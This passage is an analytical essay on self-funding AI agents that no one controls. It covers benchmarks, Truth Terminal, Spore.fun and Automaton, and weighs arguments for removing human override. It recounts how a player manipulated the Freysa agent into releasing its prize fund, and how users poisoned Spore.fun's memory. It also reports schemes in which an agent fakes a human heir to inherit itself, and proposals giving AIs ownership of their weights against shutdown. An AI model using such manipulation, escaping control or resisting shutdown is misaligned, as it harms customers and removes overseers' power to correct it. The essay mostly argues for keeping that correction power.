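The condition also leaves out unpaid human work. Suppose someone at the translation firm spends half an hour a week fixing the agent, and their time is worth $30 an hour. That $15 of work is more than the agent's weekly surplus of $14. The agent's accounts would show a profit, but it would depend on a person it doesn't pay.

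### Freelance work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is the broadest test of whether agents can do work that people pay for. 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied past projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and 240 of those projects passed checks for completeness and quality. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

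When the index came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's model Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent, based on 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6 per cent. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents can probably do more now.

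Qu and colleagues cite the index as a demonstration of agents completing freelance projects on Upwork. This overstates it, because the agents had no clients and nobody paid them. But the projects have known prices, which allow a rough estimate of what the agents could have earned. The average price was $632.60. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and each agent succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, the figures would be as follows:

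| Agent | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The evaluators set the newer limits high enough that most projects would stay below them, so the newer agents may already be close to breaking even on this measure. In 2025, agents were probably far from breaking even.

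The estimate is generous, though. If the successes were mostly on cheaper projects, the income would be much lower. At the median price of $200, Fable 5 would earn about $32 per attempt. The evaluators also gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where the task needed it, a powerful graphics processor. A self-funding agent would have to pay for these.

The agent would also have to find clients, and the index excludes projects that require dealing with them directly. More than four in five of Fable 5's deliverables would have disappointed the client. A human freelancer with that record would soon run out of work and might lose their account.

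The agent could protect its reputation by submitting only its good work, but it would need to know which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3 per cent. Even if the judge had passed every acceptable project, more than half of the projects it passed would have failed with a client. GPT-5.5, for instance, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. Anyone who opened the 3D model would have noticed, but the judge could not reliably operate the software.

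An agent should fail less often if it sticks to audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, where the early successes were concentrated. Taking only short jobs would not help, because the agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) warn that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. Even a high score would therefore not show that an agent could do a whole job. This matters especially for an agent without an operator, because nobody else would do the rest.

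There is much less evidence of real earnings. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by someone who built an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The developer of MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, reports that it costs a dollar an hour to run continuously. A week at that rate would be $168, slightly less than the agent earned. But the earnings and the cost come from different systems, the income figure comes from the agent's builder, and one week is too short to show that readers or the publishing platform would keep paying.

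### Running a shop

Running a shop takes months of connected decisions about stock, prices and suppliers, unlike a freelance project, which ends on delivery. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, stocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The agent gave discounts to people who talked it into them, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

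Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools and stricter procedures had mostly stopped losing money. This is real progress, but people still did the physical work. The shop also had an easier start than most because it was in its owner's office, paid no rent, and sold mainly to Anthropic's own staff, who were curious about the experiment.

Simulations allow many more attempts. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. In the first results, from early 2025, the best model averaged more than four times its starting money, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one common failure, a model got a delivery's arrival time wrong and never recovered. More generally, Qu and colleagues write that an agent works from its own earlier output, so a small mistake can spread through everything that follows. Later models have done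 much better on average, but one bad run could still bankrupt an agent whose account no one refills.

Two newer simulations are more elaborate. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) lets an agent open up to four online shops on a Chinese platform. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates prices, buys stock and handles returns, and its score is the money in its bank account and platform wallet at the end. *Business Arena* (2026) has an agent run a shop that sells to businesses abroad. The simulation takes its products, prices, minimum orders and delivery times from real Alibaba.com listings, and bases demand and tariffs on published data.

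The final balance in such a simulation shows whether an agent could fund itself only if the simulation deducts the cost of running the model. An agent whose shop makes $40 a day is losing money if it uses $60 of computing a day to run the shop. Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive test measures both revenue and running costs. Until one does, a good score shows that an agent can trade, which is necessary but not sufficient for self-funding.

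### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal became famous for its money without selling any ordinary service. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as performance art, and it drew attention by posting provocative and absurd messages on X. Andreessen's $50,000 is better described as a gift because there was no business to invest in, though it is usually called an investment.

Most of Truth Terminal's fame came from GOAT, a meme token whose total market value peaked at $1 billion. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that Truth Terminal issued the token itself, but their later paper, *Sovereign Agents*, says that supporters launched it. The later account is presumably a correction. If so, Truth Terminal was the subject of other people's speculation and did not organise its own fundraising.

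The $1 billion was the tokens' market value, not the agent's income. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and other people owned most of them. Selling a large share at once would have driven the price down.

Ayrey has said in interviews that he reviewed Truth Terminal's posts before they appeared and looked after its wallet, so a person controlled both what it said in public and its money. In October 2025, a BBC headline called it a "crypto millionaire". An agent that rich can afford to run for decades, but its wealth doesn't show that it could earn enough to cover its costs once people lost interest in the token.

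### Freysa

Freysa, an AI agent launched in November 2024, controlled a prize fund that it was instructed never to release. Players paid for each message they sent to persuade it to release the money, and most of each fee went into the fund. The sender of the 482nd message won about $47,000 by convincing the model that the function for sending money out was meant for receiving it.

Freysa got its money from paying customers, so it was closer to a working business than Truth Terminal. But people paid for a chance to win the growing prize, and that reason to pay ended when somebody won. The developers designed the game, ran the software around the model and took a share of the fees. They also came up with the business idea, which is a large part of what a self-funding agent would have to do itself.

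As in the first Bankr theft, persuading the model was enough, and nobody needed to steal a key. An agent that negotiates with strangers every day would risk losing its working funds the same way.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun has the fullest public record of any project whose agents were meant to cover their own costs. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made on X between January and April 2025, traced the agents' tokens on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers.

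Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out machines with TEEs, launched the project in December 2024. Each agent issues a meme token, promotes it on X and uses the proceeds to pay for its machine. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can create child agents with slightly altered settings. If it misses the deadline, for example 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and its leftover money goes into a common fund.

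The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one agents. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a token worth $1.1 million in total.

That balance would pay for a modest server for many years, so the original agent could probably cover its bills at the time. But Hu and Rong don't report its spending or how its income changed each month, so readers can't use their figures to check the break-even condition. The money came from speculation, and the agent's posts, about 140 a day, served to keep buyers' attention. The agents had nothing else to sell when demand for meme tokens fell.

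The agents also rented their machines from Phala, whose team had created the agents. The payments were real, but they show little about whether an agent could find a host with no stake in its success. Phala earned rent and publicity from the agents whether or not buyers of the agents' tokens made money.

The record shows a great deal of human intervention in the project, although its promoters described it as running by itself. The introduction to Tong's *Love Death Robots*, an essay explaining the idea, says that the agents evolve "without human intervention". Traders and automated programs known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up each token as soon as it launched, leaving little for anyone else. The developers first wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, but ordinary buyers complained. They then wrote another that abandoned a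 launch if the early purchases looked suspicious. Hu and Rong consider these repairs crucial to the survival of later generations.

People also helped design the new agents. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes votes in which holders of a parent's token chose its children's characteristics and purpose. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam posted that he wanted no human involvement in his children's design, while Eve welcomed it. Tong used these positions to set separate rules for their descendants. Hu and Rong attribute the disagreement to the different posts in each agent's memory, not to any intention of its own. Some users also exploited that memory by repeating an insult until the agent began to use it.

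Most importantly, Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. Hu and Rong say so in 2025, yet their 2026 paper claims that even the deployer can't terminate the agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun to support its claim that agents already operate "with no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu and Fangting also use Spore.fun as proof that self-paying agents are not hypothetical.

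The developers may have removed the switch after May 2025. Without evidence that they did, the earlier account is more credible because it is based on interviews with the people who built the system. Spore.fun is therefore a poor example of an agent that nobody can stop, and the claim that nobody can stop it seems to have become stronger as later papers repeated it.

X could also have stopped the agents from reaching their audience. It limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number to use its developer interface, and has banned "inauthentic" accounts since April 2025. An agent that supports itself by promoting a token would lose most of its income if it lost its account.

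### Automaton

Automaton is an open-source agent that Sigil Wen's Conway Research published in early 2026. In *automaton*, Conway Research calls it a "sovereign AI agent" and promises that it needs no human operator. The agent has a wallet and pays for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to cheaper ways of running, and it stops if it can't pay.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of a February interview with Wen, reports that thousands of agents that pay for and run themselves were already running. They competed to make money on prediction markets and by selling software, and used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes.

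Wen has an interest in making the project sound successful, and even if these claims are accurate, they are mostly about spending. At $30 a day, the translation agent would take more than a month to make $1,000 in sales. An agent that spends that much in minutes needs an extremely profitable business, and heavy use of credits could equally mean that agents are losing money quickly.

The number of agents is also weak evidence, because anyone can fund one and it will run until the money is gone. A more useful figure would be how many were still running on income from customers after three months. Conway could publish this fairly easily because stablecoin payments leave a public record, although someone would have to separate sales from new deposits by the agents' owners.

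These agents depend on people more than the slogans suggest. Somebody has to download, install and start the software, and an agent's creator has the right to audit what it does. Wen also bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's own hosting service, to provide "more homes for automatons". An agent hosted there depends on Conway just as Spore.fun's agents depended on Phala, and Conway could presumably switch off its machine.

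COAI Research's *Position*, an analysis of the risks of such agents, treats Automaton as a sign that people could gradually lose control over the economy. So far, Automaton has shown that software can pay for computing until its funds run out, but there is no good evidence that it can replace the money it spends.

Researchers have also begun to study agents that have to stay within a budget. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) surrounds a language model with separate processes for memory, perception and evaluation, and adds a budget that works like a metabolism. The budget makes staying in operation something the agent ought to achieve. The system is a proof of concept for studying artificial life. A tight budget can give an agent a reason to earn money, but the agent may still have nothing that people want to buy.

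### Is a self-sufficient agent close?

Qu and colleagues argue that fully self-sovereign agents could exist soon, though they set no date. They point out that the necessary parts already exist. An agent can hold money in a wallet, pay for machines and AI models with cryptocurrency, do some paid work, and test changes to its own code before installing them. Someone could combine these parts, and each is getting cheaper or better.

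None of Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton has shown a steady income from ordinary customers, although the first two had plenty of money and Automaton can pay for computing automatically. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that most agents of this kind rely on a single source of money, usually meme tokens, and that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. Long tasks still go wrong, and an agent that changes its own code can break what used to work. Qu and colleagues do not expect larger models alone to solve these problems.

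Some of their evidence has already become more favourable to their claim. In April 2026, they relied on a Remote Labor Index score of 2.5 per cent. The top score has improved sixfold in about eight months, which makes it harder to argue that agents will remain too incompetent to earn a living.

They also have a reasonable reply to the objection that self-sufficiency is too difficult. An agent only needs one narrow business that is profitable often enough. The translation agent, for example, could survive if it was reliable at one kind of document and kept enough money in reserve for quiet weeks.

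Competition makes it harder for an agent to pay for itself. If a simple agent could earn a steady profit without supervision, other people would start copies of it, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the cheapest one. Qu and colleagues themselves expect copying to be cheap and profitable opportunities to fade. The translation agent's surplus was only $2 on sales of $30, so a small fall in prices would eliminate it.

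An independent agent would also compete with firms that use the same models and have a person check the results. The person costs money, but can catch a faked picture, calm an angry customer or notice that the business needs to change. The independent agent can win only if it saves more by doing without that person than it loses through unnoticed mistakes. This is most likely where the work is cheap and easy for software to check, and mistakes don't cost much.

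An agent that covers its costs for a few months in such a niche seems quite possible soon, and someone may already have one without publishing the accounts. There is much less evidence that an agent could also move between hosts, replace lost copies and find new businesses without help. Qu and colleagues require all of these abilities for their highest level, and no project has yet demonstrated them all together outside a test.

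### Why would anyone build one?

Developers who want to make money have a reason to keep control of their agents, since they may need to correct a mistake or collect the profit. Qu and colleagues reply that platforms are often the greater threat. The company that runs a platform can suspend an agent's account, limit its access or change the rules, and an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform can keep earning when that happens.

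This is a good reason to use several hosts, model providers and marketplaces, but not a reason for developers to give up their own control of the agent. The translation firm could quickly add a second server and a second model provider and still keep the main key. It would get most of the protection that Qu and colleagues describe, and could still fix the agent or take the profits.

Developers' actions so far fit this better. The Spore.fun team kept a kill switch, Ayrey looked after Truth Terminal's wallet, and the creator of an Automaton agent can inspect its actions. Hu and Fangting imagine agents that outlive their owners, but they also assume that an owner who wants income holds the keys, sets the goal and collects the surplus. In their story, the agent becomes independent only because the owner dies or loses the keys.

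Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal as a case of a developer building a partly self-sovereign agent for revenue. But it began as performance art and the money came later, so it is weak evidence that people build such agents for profit. The companies that supply such agents have a clearer financial motive, because a hosting company gets paid whenever an agent runs, even if the agent spends its owner's savings and never earns anything.

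Their other reason is that some people will build such agents without wanting a profit. They compare this with Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free software project, which all began as experiments. This reason is more convincing, because one determined person could build such an agent even if most developers prefer to keep control. However, thousands of people chose to maintain and improve those projects over the years. An abandoned agent would have to pay for its upkeep or attract its own volunteers.

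Spore.fun was an experiment in agents that pay for and run themselves. Its developers wanted to see what would happen if they left the agents alone, but they stepped in when snipers began to kill the agents off.

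## What speaks for agents that no one controls?

The Spore.fun team could repair its experiment because it had kept control. The same control would have let the team take the agents' money or shut down any agent it disliked. People who build agents that nobody can stop mostly give this kind of danger as their reason. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents, analysed ten recorded talks, and identified trust as the main motive. One interviewee said that investors needn't fear a sudden sale of an agent's tokens, because only the agent holds the keys. Another said that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody has left a back door. Others distrusted any system that concentrates so much power in one company.

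These are the builders' reasons. At least five of the thirteen builders worked for providers of decentralised computing or infrastructure, which benefit if the idea catches on. The study didn't ask customers whether they trust such agents more.

Besides trust, supporters cite freedom from gatekeepers, continuity after a death or bankruptcy, and rights for the agent itself. Each argument might justify limiting the operator, making an agent that no single party can stop, or making one that nobody can stop even by acting together, though the last is much harder to justify.

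### A promise the operator can't break

Suppose the translation business asks for payment in advance, and 200 customers deposit $10 each. The operator now holds $2,000. At the surplus of $2 a day used earlier, it would need 1,000 days to earn that much honestly, so a dishonest operator would do better to take the money and disappear. Customers can work this out, which makes it hard for an honest operator to attract them. The argument from commitment offers a way out:

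1. Customers lose if the operator takes their deposits or secretly changes the service.
2. As long as the operator can do these things, customers can't be sure that it won't.
3. An operator can give up these powers and prove it, by running published code in an enclave.
4. Therefore, customers have more reason to trust an agent whose operator has given them up.

The argument is sound but limited, and it is weaker for a well-known firm that customers can sue than for an anonymous developer in another country.

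The main difficulty is that attestation covers the code and not the model's judgement. A Spore.fun developer told Hu and colleagues that people had filled one agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned that token. An operator who can't steal the $2,000 may also be unable to stop a stranger from persuading the agent to give it away, as a player did with Freysa. Hu and colleagues consider it a paradox that users no longer have to trust the operator but have to trust a language model that makes mistakes, when nobody can step in to correct them.

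Supporters can reply that the deposits don't have to depend on the model either. If a smart contract held the $2,000 in escrow, the model would still decide how to translate a sentence, but it wouldn't decide who gets paid. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for an agent that nobody can stop, because if fixed rules protect the money, the operator can keep the power to correct or stop the agent without being able to steal the deposits.

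A kill switch that ends the agent and returns all deposits gives the operator nothing to steal. Hu and colleagues' claim that a kill switch defeats the purpose, because it leaves a person in charge, is therefore too broad. Such a switch would be a problem only where the operator could cheat by choosing when to stop the agent. Freysa's players, for example, would have had less reason to pay for messages if they had expected the developers to end the game whenever somebody came close to winning.

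An operator can also bind itself to a stopping rule. The same Spore.fun developer described one, under which the server stopped running an agent if its token's market value fell for two weeks, though the developers also had the kill switch described earlier. If an operator published such a rule and kept no discretion over it, customers would know in advance when the agent might stop. But the rule would cover only the failures its author had thought of. The Spore.fun rule, for example, would not stop an agent that did harm while its token's value kept rising.

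Some evidence also suggests that users look for a person to trust. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports interviews with core contributors to two major frameworks for building trading agents. One team said that successful agents tended to have developers who knew about trading and who identified themselves publicly, which signals commitment. Two interviews are thin evidence, and the interviewees have products to promote. Still, this is the opposite of what the argument from commitment implies. Both interviews also suggested that genuinely autonomous execution is rare, so few users have had the chance to trust an agent that no one controls.

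### Freedom from gatekeepers

People may want an agent that nobody controls even if they trust its present operator, because control can pass to someone worse. This argument is more political:

1. People will come to depend on agents to buy things, travel and deal with institutions.
2. If a few firms or governments control those agents, they can exclude people, spy on them or exploit them.
3. They can't misuse power over an agent if they have no such power.
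4. Therefore, some agents should be beyond the control of any firm or government.

Allen and colleagues trace this outlook to a movement that values building things without permission and avoiding middlemen. They say the same movement produced encrypted messaging and the file-sharing system BitTorrent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) applies this outlook to AI, proposing that agents become "economic peers to humans" on networks anyone may join.

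Many people worry that corporations will control AI agents. In *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Walsh reports a talk in which Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab predicted billions or trillions of agents, at least one for every person, and said that nine out of ten paths lead to corporate control of them. Raskar expects the result to resemble mobile phones, where people with new ideas have to work within existing systems, or social media, which about half a dozen companies control. His "nine out of ten" expresses pessimism and doesn't come from a calculation, but the concern is reasonable. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a government order, operators who depended on them had no say.

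Competition could address much of this concern without anyone giving up the power to stop an agent. If a hundred firms ran translation agents, a customer whom one firm excluded or overcharged could go to another, and each firm could still shut down its own agent when it went wrong. Raskar's remedy is closer to this than to unstoppable agents. His research initiative, Project NANDA, works on open ways for agents to identify, find and work with one another across companies, much as web pages do. Spying needs a different solution, because every firm could read its customers' documents. An enclave can hide the documents from the firm, and the firm could still keep an off switch.

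Supporters reply that competition may not last, and Raskar himself thinks consolidation more likely than not. More importantly, competing firms may all have to obey the same government. If a state banned translations of a newspaper, all hundred firms in its territory would have to refuse, but an agent without an operator would have nobody to receive the order. This is the best case for removing override power. Competition within one country doesn't solve the problem, though firms abroad might if people could reach them.

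But an agent without an operator still has suppliers, and the state could send its order to one of them. The agent is safer if its suppliers and the power to stop it are both spread over several countries. If stopping the agent required agreement from parties in, say, three of five countries, no single government could silence it, but the parties could still stop it together if it began to defraud its customers.

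Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, sketches an arrangement of this kind. An agent would lock up tokens as collateral before taking on a risky task, such as trading on live stock-exchange data. If it manipulated the market, it would automatically lose some of the collateral, and repeat offenders would be temporarily blacklisted. A panel of people could review disputed penalties and override them, so humans would be in charge without a company. Chaffer describes the proposal as purely theoretical. Its weak point is probably how the panel is selected. Members would qualify by staking reputation tokens, which could make the richest participants the new gatekeepers. Chaffer proposes capping how much anyone may stake for votes on the system's rules, but this would help only if one person couldn't pose as many people.

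*The Agent Economy* adds that people couldn't oversee millions of agents manually. This is true if oversight means approving every action, as the earlier arithmetic on approval requests shows. But it is no reason to have agents that nobody can stop, because software can watch for trouble and a person can stop one agent without having read everything the others did. The paper concludes only that agents are unmanageable without some automatic form of governance, which it aims to provide.

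### Outlasting a company or a death

Control also ends when the person or company that has it disappears. Some supporters see this as a reason to build agents that don't need anyone. "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy," one interviewee told Hu and colleagues. In full, the argument is:

1. People and organisations have wishes, or run services, that ought to outlast them.
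2. Executors and successors die, lose interest or disobey.
3. An agent with its own money that nobody can override would carry on regardless.
4. Therefore, such an agent can carry out lasting wishes more faithfully than people can.

Two papers from August 2026 explore this idea through speculative design, inventing realistic documents and products from a possible future to examine it. Neither reports an actual case of an agent outliving a person.

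*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* proposes an "agentic will", which a living person drafts in a long interview with an AI. The AI asks what the person's agent may say, spend and refuse, and for how long. The person can then talk to a simulation of the agent and revise any clause that turns out badly. After the person's death, an agent would receive the money and memories set aside for it and begin to act. People have drafted wills on the project's website, but the project has never activated one.

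In the early drafts, participants proposed modest uses of the technology. One wanted an agent to keep their social-media photos looking good for ever and to fix the bad ones. Another, whose family honours its ancestors at the Qingming festival, wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren every year and to pay for its own computing with the cryptocurrency they sent as offerings. These few preliminary observations don't show how many people would want such an agent.

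The agent has to start when the person dies, but a blockchain can't observe a death. In the paper's design, anyone can put down a deposit and file a claim that the person has died. The evidence can come from official registries, chosen witnesses or how long the person has been silent. Others can then challenge the claim, and they get more time if the evidence is weak. Any verified sign of life cancels the claim. The paper acknowledges that releasing money when a person dies can give others a motive to kill them.

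The agent would spend no more than the return on its endowment, so that the money never runs out. If it cost $28 a day to run, like the translation agent, it would need $10,220 a year, which would take an endowment of $255,500 at an illustrative return of 4 per cent. In bad years, the agent would cut back to a simple memorial, then to keeping an archive, and finally go dormant until someone sent money.

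The argument's weakness is that it assumes faithful execution is always good. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* points out that a faithful agent would have burned them. A person who writes sensible instructions in 2026 can't know how they will affect people in 2086. For similar reasons, English common law limited how long the dead could tie up property in trusts.

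The paper's answer is that people can specify in their wills how the agent may be ended, for example by several descendants signing together, a court's statement or a community vote. This would work, but only by giving somebody override power again. It also seems to conflict with the paper's claim that no relative or court could intervene once the agent is active, unless each person chooses whether to allow a stop. The people most determined to control the living would presumably not allow one.

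Hu and Fangting see the same prospect as a danger. They call an agent whose owner has died or lost the keys "feral", after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild. Their fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership. Somebody could therefore always correct the agent. A charitable foundation similarly replaces its trustees when they die.

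Hu and Fangting then describe ways to defeat their own rule. In one, thieves forge a death certificate and inherit a living person's agents. In another, an agent obtains fake human credentials, hires people to pass the identity checks and names this invented person as its heir, so that in effect it inherits itself. Hu and Fangting worked out these attacks in dialogue with language models, which shows that the attacks are conceivable but not how likely they are. The standard also binds only agents whose developers adopt it. These problems make succession harder to carry out, but they don't make an agent without a successor any safer.

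A customer who wants the translation service to survive the firm's bankruptcy has an even simpler option, which is for the firm to arrange for another operator to take over. For the service to continue, it must be able to survive the loss of any one person. An agent that nobody can change is necessary only if the goal is that nobody should ever change it.

### Rights for the agent itself

The arguments so far concern people's interests. An agent might also have a claim to be left alone for its own sake, but the most developed argument for AI rights is based on human safety. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define by its abilities rather than by consciousness. An AGI would be at least as capable as a human of pursuing long-term plans.

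1. Such systems will probably have goals that conflict with their owners' goals.
2. Under present law, the owner may switch off or reprogram a system at will, so each side has a reason to defeat the other before it acts.
3. Rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm would make continued trade worth more to both sides than a fight.
4. Therefore, giving AI systems these rights would make people safer.

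The second premise describes a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The following scores are illustrative:

| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3 each | Humans 0, AI 5 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

If the other side is peaceful, attacking earns 5 instead of 3. If the other side attacks, fighting back earns 1 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1. A peace treaty can't prevent this, because a breach might leave nobody able to enforce it in court.

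Salib and Goldstein propose many small deals instead. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Suppose such trade adds 4 to each side's score for as long as both keep the peace. Each side then scores 7 from peace, which is more than the 5 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner. But in this simplified version, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could happen even with these rights in place.

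The argument assumes that the AI has goals of its own, plans strategically and is powerful enough to be dangerous. It also assumes that people have something to sell. Critics doubt that human work would be worth anything to a far more capable AI. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that does everything better than people can gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its own time where its lead is greatest. Trade can therefore benefit both sides, but whether the AI keeps the peace depends on whether it would gain more by trading with people than by taking what they have, and comparative advantage doesn't settle that.

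Even if the argument succeeds, the right to own property doesn't include a right to keep running. Salib and Goldstein separately consider a right against arbitrary shutdown and conclude that it probably wouldn't prevent conflict. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and it creates no new wealth, so one side gains roughly what the other loses.

Companies already own property and make contracts, and a state can dissolve them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, conclude that an AI with a company's rights would raise no new problem, because the power to dissolve it is an off switch. This seems right legally, but striking a company from a register doesn't end a program that is running in an enclave.

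Alexander and Simon then consider a much stronger status, that of a natural person, whose basic rights no state can revoke. Several prominent commentators, including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and historian Yuval Harari, have warned that rights for AI would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply by distinguishing deletion from suspension. US law already permits quarantine and pretrial detention when public safety requires them. Pausing an AI while saving its model and current state would be a similar restriction, and arguably a milder one, because the AI could resume where it stopped. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likewise holds that recognising an AI as a person wouldn't entitle it to do as it liked. Alexander and Simon don't think today's language models qualify as natural persons, so their analysis concerns systems that may never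 exist.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than any of these. It proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its own model weights and the computing it needs to exist, much as a person has a right to their own body. An operator could then hardly switch off the machine, since it would belong to the AI. According to the paper, a superintelligent AI would remain loyal to such a settlement partly because it would also protect the AI from other AIs. This is much riskier than Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because people would have given up their main safeguard against the AI changing its mind.

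Contract rights may even require that somebody has power over the agent, because an AI's promises are worth less than a company's if no court can enforce them. A customer who wins a lawsuit against the translation agent collects nothing if no court can seize its money. Escrow could secure some deals in advance, but it couldn't cover compensation for harm that nobody foresaw.

### Limits on the operator, or no override at all?

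The argument from commitment justifies taking away an operator's power to seize deposits or secretly change the code. It justifies taking away the power to stop an agent only where a well-timed stop could cheat someone, as in a prize game, and even there, requiring several independent parties to agree to a stop would usually be enough. The argument from gatekeepers supports agents that no single firm or government can stop, but not agents that nobody can stop, because parties in different countries could share the power to stop them.

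Salib and Goldstein's argument supports limits on what an owner may do to an AI, and it is stronger if the AI remains subject to the courts. Only continuity can justify removing all power to override an agent, and only for someone who wants their instructions to bind the living without exception. The common law was unwilling to give the dead that much power even over property, which, unlike an AI agent, does not act on its own.

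## What speaks against agents that no one controls?

Like instructions that bind people for decades, an agent that nobody can stop does the most damage when its instructions turn out to be wrong. This is the main objection to such an agent, and it holds even if whoever launched it was honest and careful. Other objections concern what an agent might do to keep earning, why it might gather money and computing power, and the combined effect many such agents might have on everyone else.

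### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The argument from correction doesn't assume that the agent is malicious or especially capable:

1. People who set an agent's goals leave things out, and conditions change after the launch.
2. An agent that runs for long enough will therefore probably do something that its makers would want to correct.
3. If nobody can correct it, the mistake continues for as long as the agent runs.
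4. Therefore, people should keep the power to correct an agent throughout its life.

Small risks add up over a long life. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a new law, a change of supplier or a gap in its instructions makes the translation agent do something seriously wrong. Over twenty years, the chance is 64 per cent. If the fault costs customers $50 a day, a firm that fixes it within a week limits the damage to $350. A sealed agent with the same fault would cost them $18,250 in a year. (These figures are illustrative.)

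In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face defend a similar conclusion. They examined how the benefits and risks for fourteen values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, change as people hand over more control. Some benefits grow along with the risks, since an accurate agent saves more time if it needs less guidance. But they foresaw harms from full autonomy and found no clear benefit to weigh against them.

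Their definition of "fully autonomous" covers systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, which doesn't quite fit the agents discussed here. An agent on a company's server could meet the definition even though the company can switch it off, while a sealed translation agent that never writes code would not. Their reasoning still applies to the sealed agent, because it depends on people being able to say "no" when a system departs from what they want.

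Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a 1980 false alarm, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case shows how valuable a human check can be before an irreversible action. It doesn't show how often human intervention makes things worse, and the rest of the paper's evidence is a review of products and literature, not a measurement of harm.

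Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raised a related objection in February 2026 after Sigil Wen announced his self-funding agent, Automaton. In a post that ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces, he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, which seems to mean giving people less chance to react to what an AI does and change its course. He wrote that the result for now is "slop" that solves nobody's problems, and he feared an "irreversible anti-human outcome" with more powerful AI.

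Buterin also complained that Automaton isn't sovereign at all, because it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. That dependence weakens his warning about the present Automaton, since a model provider that can cut an agent off is a safeguard against the outcome he fears. His two complaints are consistent if this one is about what Wen has built and the warning is about what Wen hopes to build.

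An agent can't reliably find mistakes in the standard it uses to judge its own changes. This weakens the best reply to the argument from correction, which is that an agent could correct itself. The self-modifying agent that Qu and colleagues describe could, for instance, repair a broken payment form, but it would judge its changes by profits, failures and bans from platforms. If it was making money by misleading customers who never complained, none of the three measures would show a problem.

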